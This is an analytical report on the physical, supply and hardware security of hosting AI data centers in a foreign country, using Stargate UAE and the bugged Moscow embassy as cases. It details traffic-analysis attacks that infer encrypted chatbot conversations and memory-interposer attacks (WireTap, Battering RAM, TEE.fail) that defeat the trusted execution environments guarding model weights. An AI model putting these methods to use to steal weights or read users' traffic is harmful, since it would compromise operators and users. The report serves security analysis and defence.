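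The rules on materials address the largest failure in Moscow. The specifications separate materials that inspectors can check on site from those they cannot, such as a column containing devices that X-rays miss. Builders normally have to buy the second kind from American suppliers and ship it under constant escort or in containers that reveal tampering. If the escort loses sight of a shipment, builders may not use it. They must also keep approved materials in locked storage controlled by Americans who have passed a government security check.

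In some cases, cleared Americans may buy materials locally that can't be inspected. They have to pick items off the shelf without warning the supplier or revealing their purpose, and they typically choose among at least three suppliers. This method works for ordinary goods such as plasterboard because a spy would have to bug a whole warehouse. It would not have made the Moscow columns safe, because the factories knew which building the columns were for.

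The rules on workers would have made it much harder to tamper with the structure on site. American citizens and companies normally do the general construction, although officials can approve foreign workers with extra precautions. Cleared Americans do the finish work, such as closing up walls. Following these rules depends on the host, which can refuse visas or insist on local labor. The 1972 agreement reserved construction of the structure for Soviet workers, and the United States did not get permission to use American workers until 1992.

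Where uncleared workers do take part, the specifications call for construction surveillance technicians, who are Americans with top secret clearances and training in both building work and surveillance. For example, they watch crews run utility lines through the secure perimeter or fill trenches. In countries with a higher risk of bugging, they start when work begins on the areas next to the secure room. Enough technicians might have caught Soviet workers adding devices or junk to wet concrete, but they would not have seen inside the factories.

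Cleared American guards control the gates and screen uncleared workers and vehicles. Local guards may carry out searches under American supervision. These controls would have helped with the missing badge checks, and perhaps with the "mishaps" that disabled the cameras. Officials must also approve a security plan before awarding a contract. The plan covers who may see the drawings, which should keep a host from learning the purpose of every room.

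Even full compliance with the rules would not have stopped Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard who confessed in 1986 to helping the KGB get classified material from the old embassy. The rules also cannot make officials act on a warning. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) explains that agencies can waive a standard in exceptional cases. For rooms under an ambassador's authority, however, a 1987 law requires the State Department to certify construction security before building starts, which gives officials a formal chance to refuse approval.

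In May 2026 the US government dropped a requirement for upgrade plans that many contractors had tied to a 2028 deadline, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026). The 2021 specifications remain in force until a revised version replaces them.

### How far the comparison with a data center goes

The directive does not cover ordinary commercial data centers, but proposals for protecting AI models at Security Level 5 draw on it. That level is meant to withstand the most capable states. The division of work at Stargate UAE is still much like the one in Moscow. The host's company, Khazna, provides the building shell, power distribution and cooling, and the operator's American suppliers provide the servers.

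Khazna has had more freedom than the Soviet builders in one respect. The 1972 agreement let the Americans choose the materials for everything except the site work, foundation and structure, but Khazna ordered the campus equipment that had long delivery times. Electrical cabinets and chillers arrive as finished units, and checking inside every one would be slow. It is unclear whether American inspectors examined any of them.

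The Soviet Union was America's main adversary and had a long record of bugging American missions, while the UAE depends on American chips and military protection. The Moscow embassy case therefore shows what a builder can do, but it is a poor guide to how likely a friendly host is to do it. A hostile third country could also recruit one of Khazna's subcontractors without the Emirati government knowing.

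A hidden microphone is a weaker threat to encrypted data than to speech. People have to speak intelligibly to others in the room, so a microphone in the wall picks up the same words. In a data hall, it would mostly record fan noise. A server can encrypt data before sending it over a cable, so someone who taps the cable without the key can learn how much traffic passes and when, but cannot read the data.

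A model is also harder to steal than a conversation because it is much larger. A hidden transmitter sending 1 megabit a second would need about three months to send a one-terabyte model. That might not deter a patient host, but the operator would have more chances to notice such a long transmission.

The comparison is much stronger for information that is not yet encrypted. In 1984 the Americans discovered that the KGB had bugged 16 typewriters, 13 in Moscow and three in Leningrad, after missing the devices for about six years, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2024). Encrypting a message does not help if a device has already captured it at the keyboard. At a data center, a camera above a control room desk could record an administrator's password, and a device near a door could copy the entry code. Encryption keys matter even more than passwords, because someone who obtains a key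 may be able to read traffic that was useless without it. Cables inside the data hall are also vulnerable if the operator leaves traffic between machines unencrypted. Attacks on the servers themselves require closer access than a bugged wall provides.

Conversations among data center staff are exposed in almost the same way as those of embassy staff in Moscow were. Hyde argued that even unclassified talk was valuable to the KGB because it revealed schedules, quarrels and personal weaknesses that could help it recruit a spy. He also assumed that the Soviets had bugged the diplomats' apartments. Engineers in Abu Dhabi will talk in offices that Khazna built and live in apartments in a city that the host polices. An engineer recruited through what was overheard could be more useful to the host than the microphones themselves.

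Old bugs can also be dangerous. Hyde noted that the Americans had recently removed microphones from their Leningrad consulate that still worked after what appeared to be decades. An operator that replaces its servers removes any device hidden in them, but not one hidden in the wall. Data centers also face a danger that the embassy did not, because a device hidden in a breaker or cooling controller could shut down the hall on command without collecting any information.

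Applying the full rules for secure rooms to a data center campus would be slow. Cushman & Wakefield estimates that planning, building and approving a secure facility usually takes 12 to 24 months or longer, and most of these facilities are far smaller. Companies that chose the Gulf for speed would face the same pressure that led officials in Moscow to put the schedule ahead of inspections.

It is too late to supervise construction of the shell for the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi. The remaining option, which resembles the top hat, is to assume that the shell may contain devices and have vetted crews build the inner perimeter and install everything inside it. The embassy could leave its lower floors to less sensitive work, but a data hall fills much of its building and still depends on power and cooling equipment outside the hall.

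If an operator owned its chips and later found a serious problem, it could move them elsewhere. The landlord would be left with buildings and other equipment that had cost roughly $1.5 billion, based on Epoch AI's cost estimate for the first 200 megawatts.

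## How long a data hall lasts without the host's power, fuel and fiber

A host can stop a data center without hiding anything in the building, because it controls supplies that the site uses constantly. How soon a cut-off disrupts the site depends on ride-through, the time a site can keep working after an outside supply fails. Ride-through can be less than a minute for cooling, while a training run might continue for days or weeks without fiber.

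### The first minute

When grid power fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches the servers to batteries almost instantly. NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid, describes two common layouts in its *Incident Review*. Some sites use large UPS units of 2 to 5 megawatts, while others put units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks. A third design uses a spinning flywheel to keep a generator turning until a diesel engine takes over. Batteries usually last a few minutes, long enough to cover a brief fault or start the generators. Data center generators typically have to start within 10 to 30 seconds, according to the trade magazine Mission Critical.

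Cooling can fail before the batteries run out. In a 2017 experiment, *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia switched off both coolant pumps on a rack of 14 servers. At full load, the most powerful processors (160 watts each) ran for 23 seconds with coolant at 45°C, and 34 seconds at 20°C, before they slowed down to avoid overheating. At a quarter load, the times were 56 seconds at 45°C and 82 seconds at 20°C. Idle processors ran for at least five minutes without slowing down.

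A generator that takes 30 seconds to start would therefore be too late for some of those processors, unless the pumps also had batteries. Modern AI chips can draw 1,000 watts or more and probably overheat sooner. Vertiv, which has a commercial interest because it sells backup power and cooling equipment, warns that a high-power chip can reach its thermal limit in under a second and that most liquid-cooled installations have no dedicated backup for cooling. Independent measurements for today's chips are scarce, and the engineering society ASHRAE has sought research on coolant failures at up to 1,000 watts per chip.

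The pumps only move heat as far as the chillers, which need far more power and take time to restart. A tank of cold water can absorb the heat until the chillers restart, but 200 megawatts of servers would need about 2,900 tonnes of water for ten minutes of cooling, assuming the water warms by 10°C. That is slightly more than an Olympic swimming pool holds.

Restarting after a cooling failure may take much longer than the failure itself. Tom's Hardware reports that winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling equipment at OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and took several buildings offline for days. Oracle disputes at least part of the coverage, calling reports of problems at the site "false and incorrect" (Tom's Hardware, *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*).

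### Diesel for 200 megawatts

If the generators start and the cooling holds, the next limit is fuel. The 200 megawatts that Epoch AI projects for the first two buildings of Stargate UAE covers only the computing equipment. With 30 percent more for cooling and other overhead, a day on diesel works out as follows:

- 200 MW × 1.3 = 260 MW
- 260,000 kW × 24 hours = 6.24 million kWh
- 6.24 million kWh × 0.26 liters = 1.6 million liters of diesel
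- 1.6 million liters ÷ 36,000 liters per road tanker = 45 loads

That is one tanker every 32 minutes, day and night. The full gigawatt would need about 225 loads a day, or one every six and a half minutes.

The inputs are reasonable but not exact. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that a site's peak power is 1.2 times its computing power for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times for others, which gives 42 to 49 tanker loads. Khazna is not one of those cloud companies and Abu Dhabi is hot, so the upper end seems more likely in summer. A liter of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, so the fuel rate implies that the generators turn 38 percent of that energy into electricity, which is normal for large engines. The tanker size is typical, but smaller trucks would need more trips. The generators would burn less fuel if the servers ran below their peak.

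There is no agreed standard for how much fuel to store. A BloombergNEF analyst told Inside Climate News that some business leaders were considering 50 to 100 hours of backup because of changing rules in Texas (*Data Centers' Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace—and Problematic*). The 200-megawatt example would need 3.4 to 6.8 million liters of fuel to run that long. An operator could stretch the supply by shutting down most of the servers. At a fifth of the load, a 50-hour supply would last about ten days, which is long enough to copy data out and negotiate, but the operator would lose most of its revenue.

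Generators should not limit how long a well-designed site can run. Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets* (2013) quotes a rule from the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, that generators at sites in its top two tiers must have no limit on consecutive running hours. But a 200-megawatt site would need about 100 generators, judging by their average size in Virginia. Breathe Project, a clean-air group, counts more than 10,500 permitted units there, with 27 gigawatts of capacity. Some generators would break down during a long outage, and spare parts and mechanics would have to come in through the same gates as the fuel.

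A host can stop fuel deliveries without touching the data center. It can close the road, hold drivers at the gate for security checks, or tell a state fuel company to serve hospitals first. That last order would be hard to criticize in a real emergency.

### Whether the largest sites have full backup

The diesel example assumes that a site has enough generators to run everything. Breathe Project estimates that American data centers together had 55 gigawatts of diesel generators in 2024, more than twice their average power use that year. But Epoch AI finds that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI sites.

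Microsoft built its Fairwater site near Atlanta where grid power is very reliable, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025). This let it leave out on-site generation, UPS systems and duplicate power feeds for the AI chips, which saves money and speeds up construction. Microsoft expects 99.99 percent availability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, at the cost of a 99.9 percent design.

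The calculation makes sense for a company worried about storms and equipment faults. It does not work against a deliberate cut, because even a reliable utility can open a breaker. An operator that copied the Atlanta design abroad would have nothing to keep its chips running when the power went out. For Stargate UAE, neither the US Commerce Department's statement nor the launch announcement describes the generators.

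### Measured disturbances in Virginia

The best records of large data centers losing grid power come from northern Virginia. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic switches kept trying to reconnect the line, which produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but about 1,500 megawatts of data center load disconnected from the grid.

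The utility had not disconnected any of the load. NERC found that many of the data centers used controls that count voltage dips. After three dips within a minute, the site typically switches to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts dropped off at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours.

A similar event followed on February 17, 2025. PJM, the regional grid operator, estimates its size at about 1,500 megawatts. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* gives 1,800 megawatts, citing NERC's chief engineer.

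The largest load transfer came on July 22, 2026, when about 3,800 megawatts moved to backup generators. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives preliminary findings from the utility, Dominion, that a conductor had pulled free from its sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let it overheat. When the first 2,970 megawatts left the grid, voltage rose on the rest of the network, which caused roughly 1,100 more to disconnect. The sites returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

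These events are fairly reassuring about backup power, since thousands of megawatts of load switched to it without warning and neither NERC nor PJM reported widespread failures inside the data centers. But the events lasted hours at most, so they did not test fuel deliveries. They also occurred in a region with many older data centers that have generous backup.

A host's transmission company might be able to push a site onto diesel by interrupting its line three times in a minute, then blame a fault. Doing so every few days would wear down the generators and put pressure on the operator. PJM, a US grid operator, complains that data centers disconnect too readily, and its engineers want them to "ride through" brief dips, meaning stay connected to the grid. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, expects to have minimum requirements for this in 2027, but those would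 not bind equipment in Abu Dhabi.

An abrupt cut also disturbs the host's own grid. The 2026 event removed just under 4 percent of PJM's load at the time. At full size, Stargate UAE would draw power, including overhead, equal to more than 6 percent of the UAE's average demand in 2025, although the country's demand is growing. A host that cuts power deliberately can avoid most of the shock by turning down its power stations first, an option PJM did not have.

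Governments also have ordinary reasons to take data centers off the grid. In July 2026 the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use their backup generators during a heatwave so that residents could run their air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). A Gulf government could give the same instruction in August and cite the same reason, and an operator would find it hard to tell whether that reason was genuine.

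### A power plant on the campus

Building a power plant on site removes the grid connection as a single point of failure, and American companies are doing this on a large scale. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site capacity in part of 2026. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites an industry-wide count by the research firm Cleanview of 59 data centers with plans to generate their own power, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts.

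Most of these plants need gas, so the host can cut off the gas supply instead of the electricity supply. Gas is harder to store than diesel. At 40 percent efficiency, the 260-megawatt example would burn about 1.5 million cubic meters of gas a day. A site with no storage would lose its turbines soon after the pipeline pressure fell. If the turbines could switch to diesel, the operator would again need about 45 tankers a day.

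Permit decisions can delay a power plant before it is built. In July 2026 New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline for the fuel cells at Project Jupiter, a 2.5-gigawatt Oracle campus that is part of Stargate. Axios reports that the rejection could contribute to a delay of years. Both the state and the company were American, so a friendly relationship between host and company offers little protection against such a refusal.

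On-site plants can also be less reliable than the grid. A week after the New Mexico decision, the gas turbines at a smaller off-grid site in Virginia failed for 24 hours, and the site ran on diesel. Residents complained about fumes and noise, and a local official called for new laws on generators. A second supply would have helped. The Abilene site has both on-site gas and a grid connection, according to Epoch AI. A host that wanted to cut power to a site like this would have to cut both supplies, although in Abu Dhabi the host controls both.

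Solar panels and batteries need no fuel deliveries. But judging by the design of Masdar's round-the-clock solar project, supplying 260 megawatts would take about 1.35 gigawatts of panels and 5 gigawatt-hours of batteries. At typical densities the panels would cover much of the campus's 10 square miles, and the host could refuse to provide that land.

### Saved checkpoints

A power cut destroys little of a training run's work, because the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights and the running totals used to adjust them. After a failure, engineers reload the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. If the system saves every hour, a sudden stop loses half an hour of work on average, plus the time to restart. For the first 200 megawatts at Stargate UAE, leaving the equipment idle for half an hour costs less than $100,000.

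Developers need checkpoints anyway because large clusters fail often. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Davis explains in *AI embraces liquid cooling, but enterprise IT is slow to follow* (2025) that training can tolerate failures because it runs without live user input and brings in revenue only later. This is also why Microsoft could leave out the batteries in Atlanta.

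So a short outage does little lasting harm to training, and a long one mainly means lost time, unless the operator keeps its only checkpoints on the site. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights can take up around 14 terabytes, because it includes running totals kept during training that need several times as much space as the weights. Sending it out during five minutes of battery power would take a connection of about 370 gigabits a second. If the host cuts power and fiber together, the operator can resume elsewhere only from a copy it has already sent abroad.

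The host still has some control over how quickly a site reconnects after power returns. NERC recommends that operating agreements limit how fast large sites reconnect, because a sudden return of demand can also destabilize the grid. That gives a utility a legitimate technical reason to bring a site back slowly.

### Cable faults and shutdown orders

Accidental cable faults do little damage to cloud services. On September 6, 2025, breaks in several cables in the Red Sea near Jeddah slowed internet connections in the Gulf and South Asia, including for customers of the UAE's two carriers. Microsoft warned users of its Azure cloud to expect longer delays on traffic through the Middle East, but it rerouted the data and the service kept running. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* points out that such delays matter little for language models.

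Repairs can take much longer than rerouting. In early 2024 a cargo ship that the Houthis had attacked drifted through the Red Sea and probably cut three cables with its anchor. Fixing them took months, partly because repair ships needed permission to work in Yemeni waters. A host could similarly delay repairs in its own waters by holding up permission, even if it hadn't caused the break.

A government can order every carrier to stop service at once. Egypt did this in January 2011, and most of its networks, along with the servers on them, were unreachable from abroad for about five days. One provider that served the stock exchange stayed online for the first few days. In November 2019, Iran blocked nearly all foreign traffic for about a week while keeping many domestic services running.

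If the host cut international connections but kept domestic ones running, as Iran has done, its agencies could keep using the AI models in Abu Dhabi while customers abroad and the operator's administrators in the United States lost contact. The operator could prevent this by programming the cluster to stop when it loses contact with the administrators, but an accidental cable fault might then shut it down too.

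Kazakhstan is the clearest case of shutdown orders reaching large computing sites. In January 2022 it was one of the main countries for Bitcoin mining, and when the government turned off the internet during protests, the computing power of the global Bitcoin network fell by more than a tenth. Later that month the national grid company cut off electricity to mining sites because of a power shortage. The miners lost both internet and power within weeks because the state had other priorities, and neither order seems to have been an attempt to extract anything from them.

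Any of these shutdowns would immediately stop inference for foreign users, but training at a single site could continue. Training across several sites is more vulnerable. Microsoft has built a dedicated network connecting its AI data centers for large training jobs, and a site abroad that took part in such a job would drop out if its fiber failed.

### What satellites could carry

Satellites could replace the fiber for monitoring and control, the uses that matter most in a crisis. An ordinary Starlink terminal can upload a few tens of megabits a second, enough for administrators to monitor the machines, erase models or order a shutdown. Uploading the 14-terabyte checkpoint at 20 megabits a second, however, would take about 65 days. SpaceX has also offered much larger ground stations that carry up to 10 gigabits a second, which would cut the time to about three hours.

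A station of that size could carry a surprising amount of inference traffic because text is compact. The first 200 megawatts at Stargate UAE would power about 100,000 chips. If each produced 500 tokens (word fragments) a second at four bytes each, the text alone would need 1.6 gigabits a second. Real traffic would be many times larger, since every message carries addressing data and users also send documents, images and code. A satellite link might therefore serve the most important customers but not all of them.

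The host also has some control over this workaround. Its telecom regulator normally has to license the terminal, its customs officers can hold the equipment, and the antenna needs a place on the landlord's roof or grounds. A government willing to break its own agreements could also jam the signal. An operator would do best to install and license the link before any dispute begins.

### Ride-through by supply

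Where no public standard exists, the times in this table are estimates for a site of about 200 megawatts. The times for a particular site could be much longer or shorter, depending on its tanks and batteries.

| Supply lost | Ride-through | Workaround | Does the workaround depend on the host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power | A few minutes on batteries; none at sites without them | Diesel generators | Not until stored fuel runs low |
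| Power to coolant pumps | From under a second to about half a minute at full load | Batteries for the pumps, then generators | Not until stored fuel runs low |
| Diesel deliveries, with the grid already off | 50 to 100 hours at sites that store that much | Shut down most servers | No, but it only buys time |
| Pipeline gas for an on-site plant | Little without storage | Grid power or diesel | Yes |
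| Water for evaporative cooling | Hours to days, depending on tanks; about 7 million liters a day at full load | Water trucks, or a closed-loop design with chillers | Trucks do; chillers need more electricity |
| Fiber, for inference | None for users abroad | Send users to sites in other countries | No, if those sites have room |
| Fiber, for remote control | None | Satellite link | Partly, through licensing, site access and jamming |
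| Fiber, for training at one site | Days or weeks, until something needs outside help | Engineers on site, with checkpoints already copied abroad | Partly, through visas and the gate |

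## What experiments show about reading traffic and opening servers

A host can record all the traffic on the fiber to a campus as long as it leaves the fiber working. If it can also get someone into the data hall, it might attach a device to a server. In laboratory tests of both methods, researchers found that encrypted chatbot traffic reveals a lot about conversations, and that equipment costing less than $1,000 can defeat processor features meant to protect data from whoever holds the machine. Nobody has publicly shown that either method can copy the weights of a large model.

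### What a carrier sees in encrypted traffic

Chatbot services normally encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), which scrambles data using a secret key shared by the two ends. A carrier without the key can't read the data, but it can see the size, direction and timing of each packet. TLS does little to disguise the size of a message, because encryption normally adds only a small, fixed number of bytes.

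A chatbot's language model produces one token at a time, and many services send each token to the user immediately, so the carrier sees a stream of small packets whose sizes follow the lengths of the words. The pauses between packets also vary, partly because some text takes longer to generate. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) treats such leaks as by-products of efficient design, not defects in the encryption, so a stronger cipher would not remove them.

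In 2024 Roy Weiss and two colleagues trained a language model to guess sentences from token lengths alone. It reconstructed 27 percent of responses and identified the topic of 53 percent, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

Two Microsoft researchers, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), then tested in *Whisper Leak* whether an eavesdropper could pick out chatbot conversations about one sensitive topic. They generated 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They recorded only the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. They then trained classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) to recognize the target topic and tested them on 20 wordings the classifiers had not seen.

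The score rises when a classifier finds more of the target conversations and when fewer of its alarms are false, to a maximum of 100 percent. The best classifier scored above 97 percent on 17 of the 28 models. It scored only 82 to 84 percent on three of Google's Gemini models, perhaps because Google sent roughly 18 to 56 tokens at a time. Grouping tokens can't be the whole explanation, though, because scores were even lower (71 to 78 percent) on Amazon's Nova models, which sent only one or two tokens at a time.

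McDonald and Bar Or also projected the attack's results in mass surveillance, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic. In their projection, an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations for the same 17 models without any false alarms.

That projection is uncertain because the tests were small. The published figures imply that each included only about 2,300 unrelated questions. One false alarm among them would cut the projected share of correct alarms from 100 percent to about 10 percent, even if the classifier found half of the target conversations. A test of that size can't distinguish a false alarm rate of zero from a rate of one in 10,000. At the higher rate, an eavesdropper who found a fifth of the target conversations would get five false alarms for each correct one. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they were extrapolating, but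 they expect that a real attacker could improve the results with more data and longer conversations.

They tested three fixes on versions of GPT-4o-mini, a model that proved unusually hard to protect:

- Adding random text to each message lowered the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent.
- Sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2 to 94.8 percent.
- Inserting dummy packets lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 percent, though this typically doubles or triples the traffic.

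Grouping tokens in fives removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. Adding random text left the attack's score high, but the researchers judged that it probably made the attack impractical with current techniques. They began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or did not reply. The main results all predate those fixes.

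### Later attacks and the cable to a campus

Other researchers have tried to recover whole conversations. *NetEcho* (2025) covers seven common ways of deploying chatbots and finds their existing defenses ineffective. Its method uses a language model to refine guesses about both the prompts and the responses. Its average success rate is 95 percent, which does not mean that it recovered 95 percent of the words. The method depends on probing the service in advance and matching traffic to known text, so it may do much worse on conversations that the attacker did not anticipate.

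*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. The researchers sent 60 prompts to each of 10 models 100 times, and identified the model from its encrypted traffic with 97.7 percent accuracy. They also sorted prompts into six categories, such as coding or summarizing, and were right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for random guessing. When several AI agents worked together on a task, the researchers could identify the kind of task with up to 90.7 percent accuracy.

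These tests were easier than real surveillance. The eavesdropper had labeled examples from every model and category it might encounter. The models were small, with at most about 14 billion weights, and the researchers recorded the traffic at the user's end of the connection. Pouryousef and colleagues also assumed that the eavesdropper could tell where each conversation began and ended.

A carrier on the cable to Abu Dhabi might not be able to do that. A user's connection often ends at a gateway nearer the user, and the provider then sends many users' requests to the data center over its own encrypted links. The carrier would see thousands of conversations mixed together. The host can monitor people inside its own borders more easily, because carriers such as e& and du connect their homes and offices directly and can record each connection separately. But it can do this wherever the servers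 are. Moving a data center to the UAE therefore adds less to the host's surveillance powers than one would expect from the laboratory accuracy figures.

The operator can also hide the pattern on its own links by sending packets of equal size at a constant rate, whether or not there is anything to send. McDonald and Bar Or say this gives strong protection but uses a lot of bandwidth. That would matter less on a dedicated fiber that the operator has already paid for. Without padding, the carrier could learn when the site is busy, and might guess that a transfer of about a terabyte was a new model arriving.

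A host could also store the encrypted traffic to try to read it later. A future quantum computer may be able to break some of the methods TLS uses to agree on keys. Newer methods are meant to resist quantum computers, and an operator sending model weights abroad has good reason to use them. Most conversations and most models would lose their value over the years.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

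Encryption can protect data on a cable or a disk, but a processor has to work on the readable version. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that reduces this exposure by isolating a program and encrypting its data in memory, using keys that the machine's administrator never holds. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a shared server), while Intel's older SGX protects smaller pieces of software. Companies already use TEEs to train proprietary AI models, according to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*.

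Nvidia has extended confidential computing to GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the system encrypts the links between the main processor and the GPUs, and the links among the GPUs, so the model's weights stay protected as they move around the machine.

The weights have to be readable inside a GPU's memory. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, note that this memory sits in the same sealed package as the chip, and that an attacker who opened the package to probe it would probably destroy the silicon. They also stress that Nvidia's protection relies on a TEE in the main processor, made by a company such as Intel or AMD, so a break in that processor undermines the GPU's protection too.

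An operator checks a remote TEE through attestation. The processor measures the software it has loaded and signs a statement of the result with a secret key. The manufacturer's certificate confirms that this signing key belongs to a genuine chip. If the operator accepts the statement, it can release the key that decrypts its model.

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are especially attractive in a building the operator doesn't own. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI could in principle keep the decryption key in the United States and release it only to machines that passed attestation. Whoever owned or repaired those machines would see only encrypted data. However, Gu and colleagues point out that TEEs don't protect availability, so the host could still turn off the power.

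### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

In 2025 researchers published three attacks on the memory encryption behind this protection. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board between a server's memory and the rest of the machine. WireTap and TEE.fail came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham.

The shared weakness is that the encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result. Someone watching the memory can recognize repeated values without the key and gradually work out what some of them mean. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that Intel's earlier encryption for desktop processors didn't have this flaw but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel adopted the weaker design when it raised the limit to 1 terabyte for servers.

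The WireTap attack only reads traffic. It targeted SGX on Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors, which use DDR4 memory. Within 45 minutes, the team extracted the key that signs attestation statements, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

Battering RAM also works on DDR4 machines, but it actively interferes with memory access and affects AMD's SEV-SNP as well as Intel's SGX (The Hacker News, 2025). Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, which gets it past the checks that Intel and AMD added after an earlier attack. It then redirects protected memory addresses to places the attacker controls. On Intel machines, this let the researchers read and change protected data at will. The device cost less than 50 euros, and KU Leuven warns that an attacker could use it without leaving a trace.

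TEE.fail extended the listening attack to newer DDR5 memory. Chuang and colleagues tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 processors, using equipment they built from second-hand parts for under $1,000. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues had put the cost at around $170,000 in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, a study that tracked which memory addresses a protected program used. Hobbyists can now afford the equipment, and a state easily can.

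For a host, getting control of the server's operating system would be a bigger obstacle than money. Chuang and colleagues needed full control of it as well as physical access. Their equipment could monitor only one of the machine's memory channels, so they changed the core of the operating system to send the data they wanted through that channel. A TEE is supposed to withstand an attacker with this much control. But if Americans hold the administrator accounts, a technician from the host's side who reaches the motherboard has physical access without control of the operating system. The technician would need stolen credentials or would have to restart the server with different software, and the operator should notice the server going offline.

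On the Intel machine, the team extracted a key that let them sign false attestation statements. The machine had the latest updates, and Intel's system rated it fully trusted. On the AMD machine, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, despite a new AMD feature for hiding encrypted memory from the server's administrator.

The team defeated the attestation of Nvidia's chip without breaking the chip itself. With the stolen Intel key, they could pass off an ordinary machine as a TEE, and they presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Their AI software then passed Nvidia's checks while running without TEE protection.

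A host could buy a similar server, extract a key from it in its own laboratory, and use it to present a machine there as trustworthy. This may be more useful to the host than tampering with a server in a guarded hall. An operator that released its weights to any machine with a valid attestation would then be sending the host a readable copy. An operator that releases weights only to servers on a list of its own machines would be much harder to fool.

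### Why Intel and AMD plan no repair

Neither manufacturer disputes that the attacks work. Intel (2025) said in response to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against tampering. It declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of security flaws. It recommended an integrity setting on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, which can help against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM.

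When the third attack appeared, Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025) and listed fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms concerned. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company "does not plan to provide mitigations" because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

The manufacturers' position suits a cloud company that guards its own building and mainly wants to reassure customers about software attacks and curious administrators. It is much less helpful to an operator whose landlord might be the attacker. Intel advises anyone relying on a TEE to understand how well the machine's owner protects it physically, but an operator in someone else's building hoped to avoid that question. KU Leuven gave data center maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance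 as examples of how an attacker might reach a motherboard.

Software updates can't solve the underlying problem. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the encryption engine in existing processors. A redesigned chip could solve the problem, but Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes.

### Fixes and further attacks in 2026

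Engineers have tried to prove where a machine is, or at least who manages it. Under Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, a server's owner signs a certificate containing the machine's unique identifier. AMD offers registered cloud companies a similar feature. Sakurai's TEE Anchor lets any organization sign such certificates for Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and adds only about 5 milliseconds to each check. A key stolen from a machine in the host's laboratory would then be useless, because that machine's identifier would not be on the operator's list.

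These schemes don't protect a server that an attacker can physically reach. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who get at the organization's own machines through poor security or a compromised supply chain. At Stargate UAE, if G42 owns the chips and signs the certificates, those certificates prove that the machines belong to G42, which is not what OpenAI needs to know. OpenAI or Oracle would have to keep its own list of the machines and control the room they are in.

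*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to extract a root secret from AMD's Milan server processors using software alone, without an interposer. The processor uses this secret to derive the keys that sign its attestation statements. Milan dates from 2021 and few new AI clusters would use it, but the result undermines the assumption that an attacker must at least open the server.

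Large models run on several GPUs at once, which creates another difficulty. Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time on their equipment, and they found much of Nvidia's design undocumented. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes newer B300 systems in which eight GPUs share a switching network. The software that manages this network runs outside the protected virtual machine, so it is unclear how far a customer has to trust whoever runs that software.

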